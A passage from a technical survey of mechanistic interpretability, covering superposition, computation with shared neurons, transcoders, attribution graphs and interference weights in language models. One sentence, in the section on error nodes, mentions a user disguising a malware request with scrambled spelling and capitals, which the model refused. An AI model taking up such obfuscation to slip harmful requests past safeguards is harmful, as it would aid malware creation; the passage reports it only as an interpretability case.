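An inactive feature then reads as roughly 0 ± 0.16 and an active one as 1 ± 0.16. These are easy to tell apart for a single feature. But if the stream holds 100,000 features and the noise follows a bell curve, about 100 inactive features exceed a cutoff of 0.5, five times the 20 that are active. Raising the cutoff to 0.7, which a neuron can do with a negative bias, leaves about one false reading and misses about 3% of the active features. With 80 active features, the noise doubles to 0.32, and about 1,500 inactive ones pass the higher cutoff. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the total number stored.

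In the worst case, all 20 overlaps have the same sign and add up to 20 × 0.036 = 0.72, far more than in the typical case. By this reasoning, keeping the error below ε for every combination of k active features takes a width of about k²/ε². Shi and colleagues cite a proof that no single linear readout can do much better. The required width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Algorithms that search for the sparsest explanation of h need a width that grows only linearly with k, but a transformer layer starts by multiplying the stream by a fixed matrix, which is a linear readout.

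These numbers give only a rough scale, because real features have unequal strengths and training does not place their directions at random. The same overlaps also create virtual weights between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature requires only that a later layer can read it back. Computation in superposition is harder, because a layer has to produce more new features than it has neurons.

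Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature, enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the model handled more of them by having them share neurons. In one pattern, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and adds half the result to output 1 and twice the result to output 2. If x₂ = −1, output 2 correctly receives 1 and output 1 receives an error of only 0.25. If x₁ = 1, output 1 correctly receives 1 but output 2 receives 4. A second neuron corrects this by pushing output 2 below zero, which the final ReLU turns into zero.

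Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task with many more outputs, computing the logical AND of every pair among m features that are each 0 or 1. One neuron can compute a single AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, this approach would take 499,500 neurons. Their construction shares neurons as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron fires if at least two features in its subset are active.
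2. To read the AND of two particular features, average all the neurons connected to both.
3. If both features are active, every one of these neurons fires. If not, a neuron fires only when other features in its subset happen to be active. This is rare for sparse inputs, so averaging leaves only a small error.

For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log m, where m is the total number of features, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These growth rates describe very large m. For a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the formula gives no practical estimate.

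Errors build up when such layers follow one another. Hänni and colleagues therefore placed an error-correction layer after each computing layer, which let a network of width d imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 over many steps. If a model corrects errors, small changes to an activation should barely affect its output. Researchers have found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence, from perturbing large language models, that the correction is specific to features.

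The team also proved that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable. A probe can therefore detect a combination such as "in French and about cooking" even if the model didn't learn to represent it during training and no later component uses it.

### Limits on computation

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. They considered a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, with only its parameters changing from list to list. In the error-free case, the argument is a count:

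1. Any m′ different ANDs can appear in m′! different orders, so specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits.
2. A network with a few n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds about n² bits.
3. Therefore n must be at least about √(m′ log m′), and n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

By contrast, the number of sparse features that n dimensions can store grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to their lower bound and can run many such steps without accumulating errors. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler and colleagues (2025) found that small networks trained in the usual way use one of the same techniques, routing inputs to shared groups of neurons.

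This lower bound applies to a design that has to accommodate every possible list of ANDs. The construction by Hänni and colleagues doesn't violate it, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons. It always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. They proposed packing T small networks, each with N parameters, into one large network that runs only k of them on any input. Each small network has its own random subspace of the large residual stream, and several neurons in the large network jointly compute each neuron of a small one, so that averaging can remove most errors. The large network needs roughly kTN parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the small networks are 10 units wide, the large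 one is 1,000 wide, and two are active at a time, the large network could hold about 1,000² / (2 × 10²) = 5,000 small networks, compared with 100 if each had a separate block.

The authors later added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that errors grew too much over several layers and offers a corrected construction. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected version with handwritten weights. According to a comment under that post, it works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where d and D are the widths of the small and large networks. In the example above, this allows only 40 small networks, fewer than separate blocks would hold. Sharing fits more small networks than separate blocks only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide as the small ones, so the asymptotic formula is of little use for networks of this size.

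### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

These constructions don't show that training produces computation in superposition. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a trained model that seemed to compute in superposition. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its average loss per feature was below 0.083, the loss of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

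Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The model embedded its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, so its residual connection leaked a little of each input into the other outputs. Cancelling this leakage became part of the neurons' task. The setup is mathematically equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

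y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. With M set to zero, the model no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A model trained with mixing also fell back to the simple solution's loss when the team continued training it without mixing. As the mixing became stronger, the advantage first grew and then shrank. The team couldn't fully explain the trained weights, but the experiments are strong evidence that the low loss came from the mixing term.

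In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and replaced the squared-error loss with the fourth power of the error. Fifty errors of size 1 and a hundred errors of size 0.7 have almost the same total squared error, 50 and 49, but their fourth powers add up to 50 and 24. The new loss therefore strongly favours spreading the error over all the features.

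The resulting network handled all 100 features about equally well. Each feature activated its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the second feature always had the strongest output. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high. The network's outputs were smaller than the correct values, which limited interference with inactive features. These results are much better evidence for computation in superposition, but when trained with ordinary squared error, the same network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. It is not yet known whether a language model's training objective favours sharing neurons in this way.

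### Superposition across attention heads

A single function may also be spread across several attention heads. A head's OV circuit reads each source token separately, so what it copies from one token cannot depend directly on another token. Heads can get around this limit through their attention patterns, as in the even-or-odd task described earlier.

A toy model with one attention layer shows how two heads can divide a task. The model receives a sequence that ends in 0 and contains two numbers from 1 to 4, and each pair of numbers has its own arbitrary answer. In the solution that training usually found, the heads prioritize the numbers in opposite orders. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second follows the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

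If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, which implies that there is no 2, and raises the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to the 4, which implies that there is no 1, and raises the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. Direct logit attribution for either head would show it promoting three answers, and the correct one stands out only when the two heads' contributions are added.

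A single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task, so the model does not have to spread the computation across heads. It is debatable whether such cases count as superposition. In a related two-head model at Anthropic, one head produced an answer and the other cancelled it if a required token was missing. The researchers considered this closer to building a complex feature from simpler ones than to superposition.

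### Doubts about directions and polysemantic neurons

The toy models assume that each feature is a single direction whose strength varies, as do most methods that learn a dictionary of feature directions from activations. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some concepts span several dimensions and some quantities vary along curves. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle. An analyst who assigns one direction to each day will count seven features in two dimensions and infer superposition, although the model may be using a single two-dimensional feature. In some toy models, correlated features that overlap help to reconstruct one another, so overlap is not always noise.

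Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence for superposition. Two features can lie along orthogonal directions at 45° to two neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and a linear readout can separate the features perfectly. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them, and that some forms of regularisation preserve this arrangement. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Widening a layer would relieve a shortage of dimensions but might not prevent accidental sharing.

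## Circuits built from learned features

Because neurons are polysemantic, circuits built from them are hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore trained auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as features with clearer meanings, and built circuits from those features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reads an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one position, and reconstructs it from a much larger set of features:

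f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec f + b′

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the feature stands for. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active on any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training also has to limit the length of the columns of W_dec, or the network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening those columns.

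In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits", whose nodes are learned features, for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They had to estimate the features' effects from gradients, because a feature usually acts on later ones through many non-linear MLP neurons.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target:

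| Network | Reads | Reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | The same vector |
| Transcoder | An MLP layer's input | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs of all MLP layers | The outputs of all MLP layers, with each feature writing to its own layer and every later one |

Transcoder features replace the neurons, so the direct effect of one feature on a later one is its activation times a fixed virtual weight. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to re-examine GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing year ranges. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that such features form an exactly linear graph for any input when attention patterns are held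 fixed. A single forward and backward pass is then enough to find a circuit.

### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. If xˡ is the stream that layer l reads and yˡ is its MLP's output, then

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. The training loss is

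Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,ᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where ‖W_dec,ᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

In a cross-layer transcoder, features write to many layers because models often repeat a computation across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

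The team trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Replacing the MLP outputs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

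### Attribution graphs and error nodes

A replacement that disagrees with the model so often can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors by which normalisation divides the stream. Freeze both.
2. At every layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's true output and the features' reconstruction.

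The corrected version matches the original's activations and logits exactly, but only on this prompt. Step 2 guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two work alike.

With everything else frozen, an attribution graph can show how each feature got its activation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and the corrections from step 2, called error nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

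A(s → t) = aₛ wₛₜ

where wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the threshold. Suppose one feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, another contributes 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total is 1.8. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace the 0.4 any further back.

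Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, the team takes the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and divides them by their total, which in this example gives shares of 67%, 20% and 13%. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of one node on another over paths of every length. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

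Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained. The completeness score is the share of input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It is lower because the explained shares multiply across steps. If each of three steps is 80% explained, only 0.8³ = 51% of the influence can be traced to the tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the unpruned graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers completeness further. On a prompt about an acronym, it was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph of 55 nodes.

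### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could infer Texas first, or it could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both routes in the attribution graph. After they grouped related features by hand, the main paths were:

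- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin".
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin".
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

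For a more specific test, the researchers collected the "California" features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some required a stronger intervention.

The change in the answer is better evidence than the changes in other features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their interventions are almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the altered feature writes a known vector and the next feature reads it through fixed weights. Only later effects can differ from what the graph predicts. The answer "Sacramento" is one of these later effects, and it shows that the model can get from a state to its capital by this route. It doesn't show how much the normal answer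 depends on this route, because the model also has a shortcut and the intervention was strong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need negative multiples because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

The example was also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graphs' influence scores. When they made the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement, the results pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over later layers.

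Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on smaller models. Anthropic released open-source tools in May 2025, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August, according to a joint review by five organisations that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what a head copied from an earlier position but not why the head attended there. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph shows "Sally" features on the earlier token raising the logit of "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is what leads an induction head to attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a step backwards from the 2021 work on two-layer models.

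Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part by splitting up attention scores. Let the stream at the attending position be a sum of features aᵢuᵢ, and at the attended position a sum of features bⱼvⱼ. Leaving out biases and reconstruction errors, a head's score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size.

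Researchers also need to know which attention head carried each edge. With transcoders this is impractical, because an edge that spans many layers can run through a vast number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and passes through at most one head. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, a problem transcoders had solved.

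In the Aunt Sally example, some heads first copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, the same change took fewer than half as many heads, so other heads had been compensating.

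The team also used the method to find a mechanism they had not expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the colour is right for a banana, and another set does so if it is wrong. The model didn't seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

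These explain scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at other positions but cannot automatically pick out the important ones. Work from 2026 still uses graphs with frozen attention. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the edges in its graphs are exact but leave out a feature's effect on attention patterns.

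Researchers can also replace the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a substitute with many more heads than the original layer. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active per token. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs that combine this substitute with transcoders, including one for the Dallas example on the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

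### Errors and silent features

Error nodes can block an explanation completely. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they studied how the model recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

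Larger transcoders reduce the error with diminishing returns and also split features more finely. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Researchers therefore have to group features by hand, as in the Dallas graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also processes images, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

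The error varies widely between layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator and trains 32 transcoders. Their normalised error was at most 0.011 for the MLP layers that process the text prompt, but between 0.04 and 0.30 for those that process the image.

A graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so it may hallucinate because those features are off. To find such features, researchers compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

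### Replacements that compute the answer differently

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output perfectly while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learned the same solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated example, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this example and produced the entire output for it.

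The replacement layer has a feature for the repeated example that the original layer lacks. Training favours this feature because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when three are. Near the repeated example, raising the replacement layer's second input also raises its first output. The two are unrelated in the original layer, so an attribution graph would show a connection that doesn't exist there.

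Olah's partial remedy is to penalise differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the real layer. In the toy model this removed the false feature but slightly distorted others. Olah calls the results very preliminary and doubts that an exact match is desirable, since superposition adds noise to the real layer's derivatives.

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates in a handwritten network. The network computes

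(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

in two steps. Its first layer works out the two XORs, and its second layer checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder kept the two steps.

The loss encourages this shortcut because it penalizes the combined length of the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Penalizing each layer's vector separately would remove this advantage, but the researchers had not yet tested that change.

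The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is easy to learn. It may be harder to learn one for a language model. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had no such imbalance. For a software licence passage that Gemma 2 2B has memorised, per-layer transcoders revealed general features for lists of verbs, and steering on them changed the verb form in other texts too. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features, which made the passage look purely memorised. The true circuit is unknown, so the cross-layer account could still be right.

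Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk in 2025. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph hides this. They accept the risk because collapsed chains are much easier to read and less likely to break at a missing feature, and they rely on interventions to catch mistakes. The joint review also found that cross-layer transcoders generally achieve better replacement scores, though not dramatically so. But those scores can't settle the dispute, because skipping a real step tends to raise the score by leaving fewer places for error to enter.

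### One prompt at a time

The joint review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one group of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit unchanged, as the graph would suggest. Other researchers studied many sums together and found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The graphs instead contain lookup tables for particular digits, because transcoder training preserves information but not necessarily its geometry.

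Virtual weights between features apply to every prompt, but many are interference weights that play no part in the model's behaviour. This is one reason to study single prompts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also narrows the analysis, using features that represent only what changed between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. Its graphs treat the base model as a medium through which those features interact.

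Researchers may not always need learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on the subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues used. Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the MLP layer's output coordinates instead of its neurons and assigned credit with a noisier method. Neurons belong to the original model, so they leave no reconstruction error and can't introduce a false mechanism. They may still be harder to interpret. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, which used language models to judge interpretability.

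## Interference weights between features

A table of all virtual weights between features could in principle describe a model's circuits in general. The obstacle is interference weights, which connect features that have no functional relation. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding them was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

### Why correct features are not enough

Suppose researchers had found a model's true features. One layer writes n of them to a stream with m dimensions, and each of n features in the next layer should respond to exactly one of them. The ideal table of weights has non-zero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is n. The virtual weights are the product of a matrix that maps n features down to m dimensions and another that maps them back up, so their rank is at most m. If n is larger than m,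 the model can't have the ideal table, and if every diagonal entry is non-zero, some of the others must also be non-zero.

The unwanted entries also can't all be tiny. If each of n features is written and read along the same direction, of length 1, in a space of m dimensions, the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/m. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sum is at least 500. The diagonal entries contribute 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries add up to at least 400, which makes their typical size at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.20.

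Overlap between features in the residual stream makes the weights between them overlap too, which Anthropic's researchers call weight superposition. Shi and colleagues describe how a single virtual weight picks up a contribution from every overlapping feature, in proportion to the overlap.

In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, the readings for feature 1, (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), are one row of a table of virtual weights, and only the first entry is wanted. The larger unwanted weights add less to the loss, so the size of a virtual weight does not reliably indicate its effect. Suppose each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and otherwise 0, there is no bias, and we consider two features at a time. A weight of 0.31 adds a squared error of 0.31² whenever its source is active, which averages 0.0048 per input. A weight of −0.81 has no effect when its target is inactive,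 because the ReLU removes the negative reading. It adds a squared error of 0.81² only when both features are active, which averages 0.0016 per input.

### The toy model as an identity circuit

In July 2025, Olah and colleagues used the superposition toy model to study these weights. The model's two equations combine into

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Earlier work had treated W as a way of storing features. The same equation also describes a simple circuit in superposition that should copy each input feature to the matching output. Its virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. The correct circuit is the identity, so the wanted weights are those on the diagonal.

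The note gives two definitions of interference. The first splits the table into two parts:

U = ideal weights + interference weights

The ideal weights are roughly those the model would have if training could set every virtual weight separately. The second definition uses the loss contribution ΔL(Uᵢⱼ), which is the rise in loss when that one weight is set to zero. A weight is real if the loss clearly rises, and interference if it falls or stays about the same. Suppose a weight would ideally be 1 but is 0.8 in the trained model. Under the first definition, the interference is the difference, −0.2. Under the second, the whole weight is real because removing it raises the loss.

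Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply. The 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder form roughly 10¹⁵ pairs. The first definition requires training a table of that size, and the second requires an ablation for every entry.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds, and plotted each weight in one copy against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between them, as expected if they depend on where training happened to place the features. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 between two one-layer language models, which first suggested that real models have interference weights.

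### Real and interference weights of the same size

Interference weights are not always small, so researchers cannot reliably discard them with a simple cut-off. For example, one feature in the 2023 language models responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, and its plausible connections overlap in size with its implausible ones.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a circuit that mixes its inputs,

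y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a sparse random matrix and v is a constant. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, using separate matrices to write and read them. Real and interference weights then overlapped strongly, but only if training stopped early. The team found no settings in which all the properties they wanted survived training to convergence, so how much overlap to expect in a fully trained model remained open.

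Another experiment suggests why some interference weights become very large. It used two groups of 100 features, and the two groups were never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. A weight between two features that never occur together doesn't increase the training loss, so training doesn't keep it small.

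Recovering the real weights mathematically may be difficult. Compressed sensing can reconstruct a sparse list of numbers from a few linear combinations of them, but it would work here only if the real weights combined linearly. Suppose a circuit must double two features that share one dimension, one stored as positive values and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the features' separate weights would give 4. The shared weight here behaves more like their maximum than their sum.

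### Weighting by coactivation

Cheaper methods estimate how much a connection is used. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a virtual weight w by the source feature's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is also active:

ERA = w × E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues adopted this measure from earlier transcoder work and added a target-weighted form, TWERA:

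TWERA = w × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Suppose the target feature is active on two of 100 tokens, with strengths 1 and 9, and the source feature is active on only one of those two, with strength 2. ERA is 0.02w whichever of the two tokens it is. TWERA is 0.2w if the target's strength on that token is 1, and 1.8w if it is 9. Both measures are zero for features that are never active together, however large the weight w between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens.

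*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this reweighting can make TWERA differ greatly from the original weights and makes it depend on the dataset used to measure coactivation, so TWERA no longer describes the model independently of its inputs. ERA and TWERA also measure the effect on the target feature, which may have little influence on the output.

In a toy model where researchers can measure the loss directly, Arora and colleagues applied MAttr, their method for learning a ranking of components, to a 128 × 128 table of virtual weights. They then set every weight outside the top k to zero. The loss was lower with only the top-ranked weights than with the full table, so some interference weights raise the loss in combination as well as individually.

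### Every virtual weight of a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, which makes every path a fixed product of matrices, and replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features.

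The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 sources. Writing out every connection turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Size of table | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
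| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Attention score between two inputs | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The team's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which occurs in capitals in the titles of scientific papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because all three paths score it fairly high.

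On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The direct path should hold statistics about which token follows which, so this weight is wrong. It is unusually clear evidence of interference because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a poorly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

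Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, estimated as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability of the target token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 nats, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08. A large weight is ineffective if other paths keep its target improbable whenever its source is active.

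Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. Removing w subtracts sw from one logit, which gives

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw · 1(target comes next)]

For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because removing the weight leaves more probability for other tokens. The second term is positive, but it applies only when the target is the next token. "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only do harm. The harm is small, since the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

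The team computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness on samples, because it takes much more compute for weights that lead to features or attention scores, and because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

### What filtering reveals about single features

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place. "T" ranked first because it follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The top entries were all plausible continuations in capitals.

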